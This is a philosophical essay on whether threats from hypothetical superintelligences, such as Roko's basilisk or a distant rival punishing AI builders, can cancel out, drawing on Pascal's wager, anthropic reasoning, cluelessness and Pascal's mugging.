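A distant superintelligence might punish people who build AI, people who build it carelessly, or people who build radio telescopes. LessWrong users call it "privileging the hypothesis" when someone gives one of these possibilities serious attention without evidence that favors it over the others.

Suppose you lose a ring in a park of 10,000 square metres. You can't rule out any particular square metre, but that is no reason to start digging there. You first need a clue, such as a memory of taking off your gloves beside a certain bench.

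A superintelligence is more likely to object to AI than to astronomy, because a powerful new AI would compete with it for resources and a radio telescope wouldn't. But this gives no reason to expect it to punish the builders rather than do any of the other things it might do about a competitor.

### Minds unlike ours

Words like "rival", "threat" and "punish" describe how people and animals treat each other. We don't know how well these words apply to a mind with a completely different history.

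Bostrom's case for cosmic norms shows how much reasoning about such minds takes for granted. It works like a ladder of assumptions, in which each rung depends on those below it:

1. Superintelligences and aliens are rational in some sense that we would recognize.
2. At least some of them can coordinate on a large scale, perhaps acausally.
3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
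4. Some of these preferences give us moral or selfish reasons to act.
5. A superintelligence could discover what the preferences are.

The first rung has some support, since a being that kept wasting resources on contradictory plans would be less likely to last. But bacteria have spread across the Earth without planning anything. Milan Ćirković has suggested that intelligence might even fade in a civilization so well adapted to its surroundings that it is rarely surprised.

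The counterargument doesn't require large-scale coordination, because one hostile being would be enough. But it does require humans to work out what that distant being wants before they build a superintelligence. Bostrom can leave much of the work of discovering cosmic norms to the superintelligence itself, whereas someone deciding whether to build one can't wait for its answer. He acknowledges that, without a message from the host, our own thinking about morality may be our only evidence of its moral views. If so, we could easily mistake a human habit of thought for a discovery about the host.

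### What our own existence tells us

How likely it is that a distant superintelligence exists depends partly on what we can learn from the fact that we exist, which is disputed. *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith, 2022) introduces the dispute with a thought experiment. You wake up alone in a white room and read a message from God on the wall. God tossed a fair coin and created one person in a room like yours if it landed heads, or a million if it landed tails. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

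Under the self-indication assumption, you weight each possibility by the number of people in your situation that it contains. Heads gets ½ × 1 and tails gets ½ × 1,000,000, so the chance of heads is about one in a million.

Under the rival self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some "reference class" of observers. You weigh each possibility by the fraction of that class in your situation, rather than by the number. Everyone is in a white room whichever way the coin landed, so you have learned nothing about the coin, and the chance of heads is still one half.

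Both assumptions have strange consequences. Suppose two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers in our situation. Under the self-indication assumption, a philosopher could conclude that this theory is a trillion times as likely, and that physicists needn't run the experiment that would settle the matter. Under the self-sampling assumption, if a fair coin landing tails would lead to the creation of a vast number of people, you can be extremely confident before the toss that it will land heads. Carlsmith prefers the self-indication assumption, though he thinks its implications for the real world are unclear. For example, if both theories imply infinitely many people like us, we can't simply compare the numbers.

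Favouring worlds with more people like us isn't the same as favouring worlds with more superintelligences. Suppose two possible worlds are equally likely at first. Both contain a million people in our situation, but the second also contains 99 million superintelligent minds. Under the self-indication assumption, they remain equally likely because they contain the same number of people like us. Under the self-sampling assumption, the answer depends on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. If the class includes every mind, only 1% of its members in the second world are in our situation, so the chance that we live there falls to about 1%. If it includes only humans, the chance stays at 50%.

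The self-indication assumption may even favour worlds in which most civilizations like ours fail. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* discusses Katja Grace's argument for this, which concerns the "Great Filter", whatever prevents most lifeless planets from producing civilizations that spread through space. More civilizations reach our stage of development if the main obstacle comes after it, so the assumption favours a late obstacle. The post's author first doubted this argument and then accepted it.

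These choices can reverse a conclusion about aliens. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* applies both assumptions to the same model of expanding civilizations. Under the self-indication assumption, we should be almost certain that many of these civilizations will exist in the part of the universe our signals could eventually reach. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should be about 85% confident that none will, although this figure depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

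The probability can also depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. In an example from Bostrom, a quantum coin toss determines whether there will be a simulator, which would create vast numbers of people like us. If only one result happens and we reject the self-indication assumption, the chance that we are in a simulation is about 50%. If both results happen in different branches of reality, most people like us are in simulations, so the chance could be much higher.

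### Treating possibilities as equally likely

Under the principle of indifference, you give possibilities the same probability when you have no evidence for one over another. This seems right for a coin that you know nothing about, but Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) explains that it can't work as a general rule, because the probabilities depend on how you divide the possibilities. Suppose you know only that somebody will take a book from a shelf and that its cover has a single colour. The chance of red is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if the options are ten different colours, including red.

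If we treat every possibility as equally likely, the chance that a distant superintelligence would punish only those who build a rival AI depends on how we list the possibilities. If we list only two, that it punishes only builders or that it doesn't, the chance is 50%. If it might punish builders, non-builders, both or neither, the chance is 25%. If it might harm, ignore or reward each group, there are nine combinations, and it harms only the builders in two of them, so the chance is about 22%. None of these figures is based on any information about superintelligences.

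The answer can also depend on which possibilities we treat as equally likely. Suppose we know only that the nearest superintelligence is within 1,000 light-years. The chance that it is within 500 light-years is 50% if every distance is equally likely, but 12.5% if every region of the same volume is equally likely to contain it.

Many philosophers have concluded that we should abandon the principle altogether. Greaves thinks this goes too far. Medical researchers, for example, often begin with a "flat" prior that doesn't favour any hypothesis, and we rely on their results. She argues that some restricted version of the principle must be right, even though nobody has worked out exactly how to state it.

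### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves uses this restricted indifference to answer a worry about everyday choices. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people. This may change which children they conceive and so affect the whole future, for example if one of those children becomes a murderous dictator.

In reality, these effects are unlikely to cancel out. If an act had 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total would typically be about 80 units away from zero, but you would have no idea in which direction. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does, so the two stories cancel out when you compare the expected values of helping and not helping. Greaves calls this "simple cluelessness".

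In "complex cluelessness", we have some reasons to think that one choice would systematically lead to better results, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving people nets that protect against malaria. This saves children's lives but also affects the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good or bad. The arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical, and the lack of a conclusive argument doesn't mean that each side has a 50% chance of being right.

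A distant superintelligence might punish people for wearing green, but it might equally punish people for not wearing green, and we have no reason to favour one possibility over the other. With building AI, we can identify a motive on each side. A superintelligence might object because it wants the resources for itself, or approve because it wants a trading partner. These motives rest on different assumptions, so we can't give them equal weight just because both are possible.

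*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. The distinction can indeed be hard to draw. For example, helping the old lady might make a witness slightly more likely to help somebody else, which would be a systematic reason to do it.

### Using a range of probabilities

Greaves suggests that complex cluelessness may call for imprecise credences. A person with imprecise credences keeps a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out, instead of choosing one.

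Suppose that the chance of punishment for building an AI could be anything from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 16, the extremes of the earlier table. The builder would gain 10 units from the AI and lose 10,000 if punished. At the low end, building has an expected value of almost 10. At the high end, it is 10 − 10,000/16, or −615. Building is better than stopping only if the chance is below 1 in 1,000, and the range includes chances above and below that.

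In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) proposes that one choice is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability assignment in the set. By this standard, neither building nor stopping is better in the example. They aren't equally good either. If they were, a small extra benefit from building would make it the better choice, but raising the builder's gain from 10 to 11 still leaves neither choice better.

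A supporter of precise probabilities could reply that the builder has to do something, and might as well act on a best guess. Greaves allows that this may be the right answer. DiGiovanni objects that a single number would be arbitrary, and that having to choose doesn't give the builder a reason to favour one option.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Even a range of probabilities may leave out something important, because some possibilities have never occurred to us and we understand others too vaguely to evaluate them. DiGiovanni calls this problem "unawareness". For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers both an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips and one that leaves humans 1% of it.

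We could put everything we haven't thought of into a "catch-all" hypothesis, but we would still have to decide what effect it has. The possibilities we know about may not be a fair sample, because people tend to notice ideas that interest them or that their friends discuss. A frightening story about a vengeful superintelligence also spreads more easily than a dull story about an indifferent one.

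The arguments have already changed direction twice, from Roko's AI to a jealous older superintelligence and then to a cosmic host that might welcome a newcomer. The next argument might favour building an AI or not building one.

Unknown considerations may not cancel out, even though we can't tell which way they point. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness*, a summary that shares its title with Greaves's paper, that discovering a new consideration should also change what we expect from those still undiscovered. We therefore have no reason to think that they remain exactly balanced.

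DiGiovanni thinks that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, have no justification on those grounds alone for preferring any act to any other. In one example, he supposes that research on controlling untrustworthy AIs could change the chance of a lasting AI takeover by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. He admits that he made up the numbers, and says his point is that we have no better ones.

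A builder who worries only about being punished has a narrower goal and can usually ignore what happens in distant galaxies. If the counterargument is right, the builder can no longer ignore it, because whether they suffer depends on the motives of unknown beings and on how those beings respond to one another.

*The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) objects that it is unclear where our understanding becomes too coarse for us to trust a best guess. DiGiovanni answers that this happens when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. That is a reasonable test, although people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary. It gives us less reason to trust a best guess about threats from distant superintelligences than about most questions, because almost every detail of the story is open.

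### What a chess engine can teach us

A LessWrong user who was worried about Roko's basilisk objected that we can know something about a superintelligence without being able to predict it in detail. The user's example was Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Nobody can predict its exact moves, but we can expect it to value a queen more than a pawn.

Another user answered that we have a good theory of chess and long experience of the game, but no comparable understanding of acausal trade. The first user replied that experience isn't necessary, because the queen's value follows from the simple rules of chess, and that the reasoning behind the basilisk is simple too.

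The chess example is a good reason to think we aren't completely ignorant. But we know that a queen is valuable because we know Stockfish's goal, and we don't know the goal of a distant superintelligence. In losing chess, a variant in which players win by getting rid of all their pieces, giving away a queen can be an excellent move.

A superintelligence may value matter and energy much as a chess player values a queen, because they are useful for almost any goal. We can therefore reasonably expect it to prefer having more of them, and perhaps to dislike an AI that would take them. Predicting that it will punish the AI's builders is harder, like predicting that the chess engine Stockfish will sacrifice its queen on move 30. Strong players sometimes sacrifice a queen, but only when they expect to gain more than they lose. Whether punishment would be worthwhile depends on what people on Earth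 can foresee and how they would respond, and we can't infer either from the fact that resources are valuable.

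## Do opposing threats cancel out?

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God by living as believers, even though nobody can prove that God exists. They may have to give up some pleasures, but that loss is finite, and the reward is infinite if God exists. An infinite reward multiplied by any ordinary probability above zero is still infinite, so the bet looks worth taking however unlikely God seems.

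The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager is that Pascal considered only one god. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746, "An Imam could reason just as well this way." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes two later versions. Mackie pointed out that the church that offers salvation might be that of the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more gods by suggesting that, for any number x, there might be a god who would rather contemplate x than do anything else.

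Other invented gods would reverse the wager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people for betting on him and rewards those who don't. In Roth's short story *Roko's Wager* (2022), Roko's basilisk similarly takes revenge on the people who helped to create it, because they brought it into a world of boredom and pain.

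Unbelief can compete with belief only if there might be a god who saves unbelievers and excludes believers. If the only possible gods were one who saves Christians and one who saves Muslims, nobody would know which religion to choose, but choosing neither would still be the worst bet. Adding a god who saves everyone wouldn't change that. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, calls betting on such a god a wasted bet, because that god would give you the same reward whatever you bet on.

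### Probabilities as tie-breakers

If every option has some chance of an infinite reward, every option has the same infinite expected value, even when one chance is much better than another. Duncan's chapter *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (which shares its title with Pasternack's paper) uses two lottery tickets to show how odd this is. Somebody will draw a marble from an urn of 999,999 black marbles and one white one. The first ticket wins if the marble is black, and the second wins if it is white. If the prize is a million dollars, the first ticket is obviously better. Making the prize infinite shouldn't make the second ticket just as good.

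Duncan concludes that a god who saves only sceptics can't defeat the wager just by having some chance of existing. It matters how likely each god is. Schlesinger proposed a rule for such cases: when several options have infinite expected value, choose the one that is most likely to win. Duncan prefers to represent salvation by a finite number, H, that is large enough to dwarf any earthly gain. Christian belief is then a better bet than unbelief if

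p(Christian) − p(sceptic) > f / H

Here p(Christian) is the chance of a god who saves only Christians, p(sceptic) is the chance of a god who saves only sceptics, and f is the earthly loss a believer can expect compared with an unbeliever. Because H is enormous, f / H is almost zero, so even a tiny difference between the two probabilities settles the question.

Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, reach a similar result without giving up infinite rewards. They use surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If ω is one of these infinite numbers, half of ω is less than ω, and ω − ω is zero. (In the usual treatment, half of infinity is still infinity, and infinity minus infinity has no defined value.)

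In their example, Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else. Suppose you give Zeus a 50% chance of existing, Athena 30%, Apollo 10%, and no god 10%. Following Zeus is then worth 0.5ω + 0.3ω − 0.1ω, or 0.7ω, while atheism is worth −0.1ω. Both also have a small finite value, which makes no difference here. If the chances are instead 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%, atheism is worth 0.3ω and following Zeus only 0.1ω. The best bet therefore depends on the evidence for each god, although the attraction of Pascal's wager was that it seemed to make such evidence unnecessary.

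The size of the rewards matters too. Some surreal numbers are infinitely larger than others. If Apollo's reward is infinitely larger than anything Zeus can give or take away, atheism is the best bet even when Zeus is five times as likely to exist as Apollo.

Defenders of the wager have argued that Pascal's god is more likely than the invented ones. Lycan and Schlesinger appeal to simplicity. The idea of an absolutely perfect being implies all of God's other traditional qualities, whereas a god who cares about sidewalk cracks leaves a great deal unexplained. Jordan appeals to tradition, because generations of thinkers have examined the established religions but not newly invented gods. Pasternack replies that past thinkers were intelligent but lacked much of what we now know. For centuries, for example, people believed that demons spread disease.

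Pasternack looks within Pascal's wager itself for reasons to exclude some gods. He rules out a trickster god who hands out rewards on a whim, because nobody can calculate the value of betting on such a god, and a god who forbids wagering, because a bet can't win that god's favour. These arguments don't exclude a god who saves people for wearing purple slippers, so Pasternack adds Kant's idea that practical reasoning presupposes a just universe. That idea doesn't help us compare superintelligences, which needn't be just.

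Duncan thinks we can't tell whether a god who saves only Christians is more likely than one who saves only sceptics. Scripture gives some weak support to the first, but the second would be slightly less unjust, since he would at least reward people for following the evidence. Both are very unlikely, and humans can't estimate such small probabilities accurately enough to compare them. Duncan calls this the "modest" many-gods objection. It leaves the wager indeterminate, with neither belief nor unbelief the better bet.

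### From gods to AIs

The same objection applies to Roko's basilisk. Another AI might punish the people who had helped to create the basilisk. In a parody on LessWrong, humans have a 10% chance of building a benevolent superintelligence and a 50% chance of building a malevolent one. Both would have the same incentive to punish people who didn't help build them, so anyone afraid of punishment should work on the most evil AI they can.

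The arithmetic is simplest with one threat on each side. Let p(pro) be the chance that you will suffer a harm H if you don't help to build an AI, because a pro-building threat is real. Let p(anti) be the chance that you will suffer the same harm if you do help, because an anti-building threat is real. The threats then give you a net reason to help of

p(pro) × H − p(anti) × H

Suppose H is 10¹² units, p(pro) is 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ and p(anti) is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹. Refusing to help has an expected harm of 1,000 units, and helping has an expected harm of 900. The two threats mostly cancel, but a difference of 100 units remains in favour of helping. If everything else that depends on your choice, such as your income and career, is worth 1 unit, that difference is a hundred times as important.

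The remainder would be smaller than 1 unit only if the two probabilities differed by less than 10⁻¹², a thousandth of p(pro). With a harm of 10¹⁵ units, they would have to match to within one part in a million. Larger punishments therefore make it harder for opposing threats to cancel. With an infinite punishment, any ordinary difference between the probabilities would be decisive. Chen and Rubio make the same point about a woman who thinks that Odin is 60% likely to be the true god and Ra 40%. If she values salvation infinitely more than money, nobody can pay her enough to bet on Ra, even if the odds were 50.001% to 49.999%.

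The punishments would also have to be equally severe. If the anti-building threat involved ten times as much harm, helping would have an expected harm of 9,000 units, which is 8,000 more than not helping. An old superintelligence might have far more resources to spend on punishment than a new one, but it might not use them that way.

A person can't escape the threats by hedging either. A LessWrong user argued that an agent facing several possible acausal partners can do favours for each of them, giving more to those more likely to exist. That may work for trade, because you can divide your resources. But you can't both build an AI and refuse to build it, and someone who did a little of each might anger both sides. Tossing a coin would give an expected harm of 950 units, compared with 900 for helping.

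### Rival AIs and a distant one

In most discussions of Roko's basilisk, the opposing AI is another one that humans might build. The counterargument uses a distant superintelligence instead, and this changes which option the threats favour. Suppose AI A would punish everyone who hadn't helped A, AI B would punish everyone who hadn't helped B, and a distant superintelligence would punish anyone who had helped either. The table shows what happens to you if only one of the three threats is real.

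| | You help A | You help B | You help neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's threat is real** | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| **B's threat is real** | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| **The distant threat is real** | Harm | Harm | No harm |

Without the last row, you wouldn't know which AI to help, but helping neither would be the worst choice. The distant superintelligence has the same role as the god who saves only sceptics, because it means that staying out of AI development could be the best choice.

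The distant superintelligence also has an advantage when its opponents are divided. Suppose ten possible AIs share the probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ equally. Helping one of them spares you 100 units of expected harm. The other nine will punish you whether you help that one or none, so they make no difference to the choice. The distant superintelligence punishes anyone who helps any of the ten, and with p(anti) at 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ this adds 900 units of expected harm. Helping one AI therefore carries 800 more units of expected harm than staying out, even though the total probability on each side is the same as before.

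This result depends on what the ten AIs want. If each would accept a donation to AI research in general, one donation would protect you from all of them, and the threats would again make helping better than not helping by 100 units. Nobody knows which of these demands an AI would make.

### Exact cancellation or an unknown sign

People who say that opposing threats cancel may mean either of two things. The strong claim is that the threats balance exactly, or so closely that the difference doesn't matter. The weaker claim is that there may be a difference that matters, but we can't tell whether it favours building or not building.

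In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben makes a version of the strong claim, but about catastrophes rather than threats. AI might destroy humanity, but humanity might also die out because it failed to build AI. Leben treats each outcome as an infinite loss. He argues that if both are plausible, the losses cancel and we should compare only the finite benefits, which favour building AI.

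But two plausible catastrophes needn't be equally likely. If building AI carries a 2% chance of extinction and not building it carries a 1% chance, building it raises the risk by one percentage point. On Chen and Rubio's arithmetic, an infinite loss multiplied by that one percentage point is still infinite, so it outweighs any finite benefit. On the usual arithmetic, the difference between two infinite losses is undefined. Either way, we can't ignore the catastrophes just because there is one on each side.

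Symmetry is the best reason to expect two threats to cancel exactly, as with the imagined punishments for wearing green and for not wearing it. The threats about building AI aren't symmetrical in this way. The threat from a human-built AI depends on what humans build and whether it would punish people for its own late arrival. The threat from a superintelligence elsewhere depends on whether one already exists, can reach us and objects to competition. Because these questions are separate, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the probabilities of the two threats matched to within a thousandth.

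The counterargument can support only the weaker claim. Suppose that each probability could be anything from 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The net reason to help could then be anything from −1,000 units (500 − 1,500) to +1,000 units (1,500 − 500). Duncan's doubts about comparing small probabilities apply more strongly here, because the gods of established religions at least have scriptures to examine.

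Even the weaker claim requires more than ordinary uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks the net reason is either +1,000 or −1,000 units but isn't sure which. If they are 55% confident that it is positive, its expected value is +100 units, the same size as the remainder in the original example. Confidence just over 50.05% would be enough to outweigh an ordinary stake of 1 unit. To keep the threats from determining the decision, we would have to say that even a slight lean in either direction is unjustified.

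If the threats balance exactly, people can ignore them and decide based on salaries, scientific benefits and ordinary dangers. If we don't know whether the threats favor building the AI on balance, their net value might lie anywhere between, say, −1,000 and +1,000. An ordinary advantage of 1 unit would shift that range only to between −999 and +1,001. The range would still include both negative and positive values, so for someone with imprecise credences, neither choice would be better. They would need another reason to set the threats aside, such as a policy of refusing to give in to any of them.

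### Arguments for the pro-building threat

People who fear the basilisk often say that it is more likely than its opposites. One of their arguments is that almost any AI would want to exist, because it can't pursue its goals otherwise. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who treats all imaginable minds as equally likely. As a LessWrong user pointed out, the AIs that humans build will not be a random sample of possible minds. Designers try to make useful AIs, and most imaginable minds would be useless.

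An AI that wants to exist wants *itself* to exist, and other AIs may get in its way. A donation that makes one superintelligence more likely may make others less likely, especially if the first one built can prevent the rest. Donors can't tell which AI their money will eventually produce. One user replied that two slightly different versions of an AI might regard themselves as the same being, much as a person remains the same after losing a brain cell. That could give near-copies a shared interest, but the AIs that humans might build could differ far more.

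The same user suggested that AIs with very different goals might form a coalition. Any AI that didn't care about humans could benefit from threatening them, so these AIs might agree to support the basilisk's threat. Another user doubted that they would be natural allies, since they might have as little in common with each other as with an AI that valued human welfare. The coalition would also have to decide which AI people should help create. An agreement to punish people for not helping "AI" would benefit a particular AI only if the help made that AI more likely to be built.

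A better argument for the basilisk is based on simplicity. An AI that punishes people for obeying Roko's basilisk seems less likely than the basilisk itself, because describing that AI requires describing the basilisk too. This counts against opponents invented only to balance the basilisk's threat. It doesn't count in the same way against a distant superintelligence that dislikes competition, because we can describe its motive without mentioning the basilisk.

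Another argument relies on fame. When people can't communicate but want to coordinate, they often choose whatever stands out. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station might both go to the big clock. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to such choices, which are now called Schelling points. Roko's basilisk is by far the best-known threat of its kind, so an AI deciding what to demand might expect people to have the basilisk's demand in mind.

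A LessWrong user replied that a story's fame among humans has very little effect on which superintelligence they build. The fame argument's defender agreed, but thought fame could still affect what the AI chose to do. This is a fair distinction, since people have to guess what a silent threat demands, and many more have heard Roko's version than any alternative. Fame would help an AI on Earth more than a superintelligence in another galaxy, which can't know what stories humans tell.

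The appeal to fame resembles Jordan's appeal to tradition, but the tradition is weaker. Jordan gives religious ideas credit because generations have examined them. Roko's argument dates from 2010, and most of the people who examined it closely rejected it. According to *Roko's basilisk*, much of the attention to the argument came from the ban on discussing it. A superintelligence that studied human records would find that many people knew about the threat but hardly any obeyed it.

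Even if a tie-breaker showed which threat was more likely, planning to obey that threat would create another problem. If agents can predict that someone will obey whichever threat has the greater expected harm, each side has a reason to make its own threat worse. In the original example, the anti-building side could reverse the person's decision by making its punishment 12% worse, which would raise the expected harm from 900 to 1,008. The other side could then respond in the same way. Duncan discusses a similar worry about religions that promise ever better heavens to outbid each other. People who refuse to obey either side give neither a reason to increase its threat.

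### An author that already exists

The threat against building also has a possible tie-breaker, because the superintelligence making it may already exist, while the basilisk has yet to be built.

This could change the arithmetic a lot. Suppose the figure of 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ for p(anti) includes a 1% chance that a superintelligence able to harm us exists. If we learned that one does exist, p(anti) would rise a hundredfold to 90 × 10⁻⁹, and helping to build an AI would have an expected harm of 90,000 units. With p(pro) unchanged, the net reason would go from 100 units in favour of helping to 89,000 against.

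We haven't made this discovery, so the tie-breaker is still conditional. We have very weak evidence for any superintelligence near enough to punish living people, but we can watch humans trying to build one. If they have a 50% chance of succeeding, and there is a 1% chance that a distant superintelligence can harm us, then p(anti) would be the smaller probability unless the distant one were at least 50 times as likely to punish builders as the new one would be to punish people who hadn't helped.

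Humanity could escape the basilisk by never building it, as Roko advised, and a superintelligence that threatens builders would then have nobody to punish. But a single engineer can't choose for everyone, and resigning won't prevent the basilisk if the project will go ahead anyway.

### Harm whichever way you choose

Opposing threats can cancel out as reasons for action and still leave both actions dangerous. In the original example, you face an expected harm of 900 units if you help and 1,000 if you don't. If p(anti) rose to equal p(pro), the threats would cancel out exactly, because the expected harm from helping would rise to 1,000 while the expected harm from refusing stayed the same.

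A LessWrong user who was frightened of acausal extortion made this objection with an example about ice cream. Perhaps one alien would punish you for ordering vanilla and another would punish you for ordering chocolate. You may as well order whichever you like, but you will suffer either way. The user thought the many-gods reply made matters worse because it added more beings who might want to hurt people.

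This is correct as a point about probability. Pasternack's reasoning about wasted bets explains why such harm doesn't affect the choice, since an outcome that is the same whatever you do can't favour one option over another. That is some comfort to someone making a decision, but it doesn't reassure anyone who wants to know whether they will be tortured.

But opposing demands may also make punishment less likely. Another user asked how it could be blackmail if the victim didn't know what the blackmailer wanted. A superintelligence that wants to stop people from building AI gains nothing by punishing those who can't tell its demand from the opposite one. If the two imagined threats don't change what people do, both superintelligences have wasted resources.

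Even if opposing threats cancel out, a superintelligence might maintain its threat only because people would obey its opponent if it stopped, just as an army may stay at a border where it gains no ground because leaving would let the other side advance. But this would give it a reason to carry out the threat only if people on Earth could tell that it had stopped, and people who had merely imagined both threats would go on imagining both.

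## How much should a tiny chance of a vast punishment count?

If opposing threats don't cancel, the size of the imagined punishment can settle the choice. In the earlier example, a difference of one in ten billion between the two probabilities was worth 100 units. Someone who imagines a punishment a thousand times worse gets 100,000 units without learning anything new about superintelligences.

### Pascal's mugging

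In *Pascal’s Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) described a stranger who asks you for five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3³, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of that many 3s, and the fourth arrow repeats the process.

You will probably think he is lying. But one common way of assigning probabilities halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. Twenty extra digits reduce the probability by a factor of about a million, while a handful of symbols can describe a number of victims far too large for that penalty to offset. The tiny probability multiplied by the number of victims is still enormous, so an agent that maximizes expected value pays. Yudkowsky expected a person to laugh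 and walk away, but he was worried about an AI that followed the rule literally.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal tomorrow with ten times the contents of his wallet. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal isn't tempted, because he doubts that the man has so much money. Ordinary promises have this safeguard because the more someone offers, the less likely he is to deliver.

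The mugger gets around it by claiming magic powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger has them and will keep his word. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The offer is therefore worth 100 days on average, a net gain of 99, so Pascal hands over his wallet. The mugger points out that he has promised nothing infinite, so Pascal can't reject the offer by doubting the mathematics of infinity.

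Pascal's mugger names a figure, but someone who fears a distant superintelligence has to guess how severe the punishment would be. Under plain expected value, the worst punishment they can imagine has the most influence on their decision, unless they also assign it a lower probability.

### Limiting how much a harm can count

One solution is a bounded utility function, which limits the size of the number representing how much an outcome matters to the person choosing. If no harm can count for more than 10⁶ units, a punishment with a probability of 10⁻⁹ has an expected harm of at most 0.001 units, however long it lasts. In the example with opposing threats, the difference of 100 units falls to at most 0.0001, so the choice depends on ordinary considerations.

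The bound is little help to someone who thinks the punishment is fairly likely. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same bound allows an expected harm of up to 100 units.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially doubtful that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, because an extra year of a bad life doesn't seem to matter less after many bad years. A limit can also lead to strange choices. Suppose the limit is 10⁶ units of badness, and 1,000 years of toothache already count as 999,990. A trillion years can then be at most 10 units worse. Someone who valued outcomes this way would rather face a 50% chance of a trillion years of toothache than a 50.1% chance of 1,000 years.

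A bound on the value of the whole universe has another odd result. If distant galaxies already contain enough happiness to bring the total close to the bound, ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that the importance of helping people here could depend on events so far away. A builder who worries only about their own suffering avoids this problem, since they don't count happiness in other galaxies.

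### Ignoring small probabilities

Another solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. But it is hard to choose the threshold. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 150 million years, so the chance of an impact in a given century is roughly 1 in 1.5 million. With a threshold of one in a million, governments would have to ignore this danger, although a collision could end civilization. With a much lower threshold, more muggers' threats would count. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), a LessWrong post, looks for a principled threshold but still leaves "a bit of arbitrariness" in the choice.

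Whether we ignore a danger can also depend on how we describe it. If we ignore any chance below 1 in a million, we would still count a 1 in 100,000 chance of punishment by a distant superintelligence. But if we divide the possible superintelligences into 100 equally likely kinds, the chance of punishment by each kind is 1 in 10 million, and we would ignore them all.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix they call "tail discounting". You rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and set aside the worst ones if their combined probability is below the threshold. You do the same with the best ones, and use both groups only to break ties. Dividing a danger into kinds no longer lets you ignore it, because the kinds stay together at the bottom of the ranking and their probabilities are added together.

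The threshold itself still causes problems. If it is one in a million, outcomes less likely than that matter only as tie-breakers, while likelier ones count in full. This means you should accept a 0.9 in a million chance of a catastrophe to avoid a 1.1 in a million chance of stubbing your toe.

A threshold also can't help much when nobody knows whether a danger's probability is above or below it. The illustrative guesses about the counterargument gave probabilities from 1 in 16 to 1 in 100 million. Someone could ignore the threat at the low end of that range but not at the high end.

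In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek proposes ignoring possibilities that are outlandish, but not those that are merely improbable. He compares the mugger with a warlord withholding medicine from millions of children. In exchange for your pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek thinks you should pay her, because snow there is extremely unlikely but wouldn't overturn anyone's understanding of the world. You may refuse the mugger, who claims he will use magic to save people in another dimension, because such magic would overturn that understanding.

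On this account, an outcome is outlandish if it can happen only under models of the world that you hardly believe. Kaczmarek added the condition about belief to deal with cases like a homemade device that would destroy the world if one theory of physics were true and do nothing if a rival theory were true. Someone torn between the theories shouldn't switch it on, even if the first theory would look absurd if the second turned out to be right. But the condition brings back the threshold problem, because we have to decide how little belief counts as hardly believing a model.

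It is hard to say whether a distant superintelligence would count as outlandish. Its existence wouldn't break any known law of nature. But Kaczmarek also treats the idea that you are a brain in a vat as outlandish, because so many of your beliefs would be false. A hidden simulator that punishes AI engineers seems similar. A superintelligence in another galaxy would require you to revise fewer of your beliefs, so the rule applies to it less clearly.

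### Making larger claims less probable

Another approach is to assign lower probabilities to larger threats. If the probability falls at least as fast as the stakes grow, a larger threat counts for no more than a smaller one.

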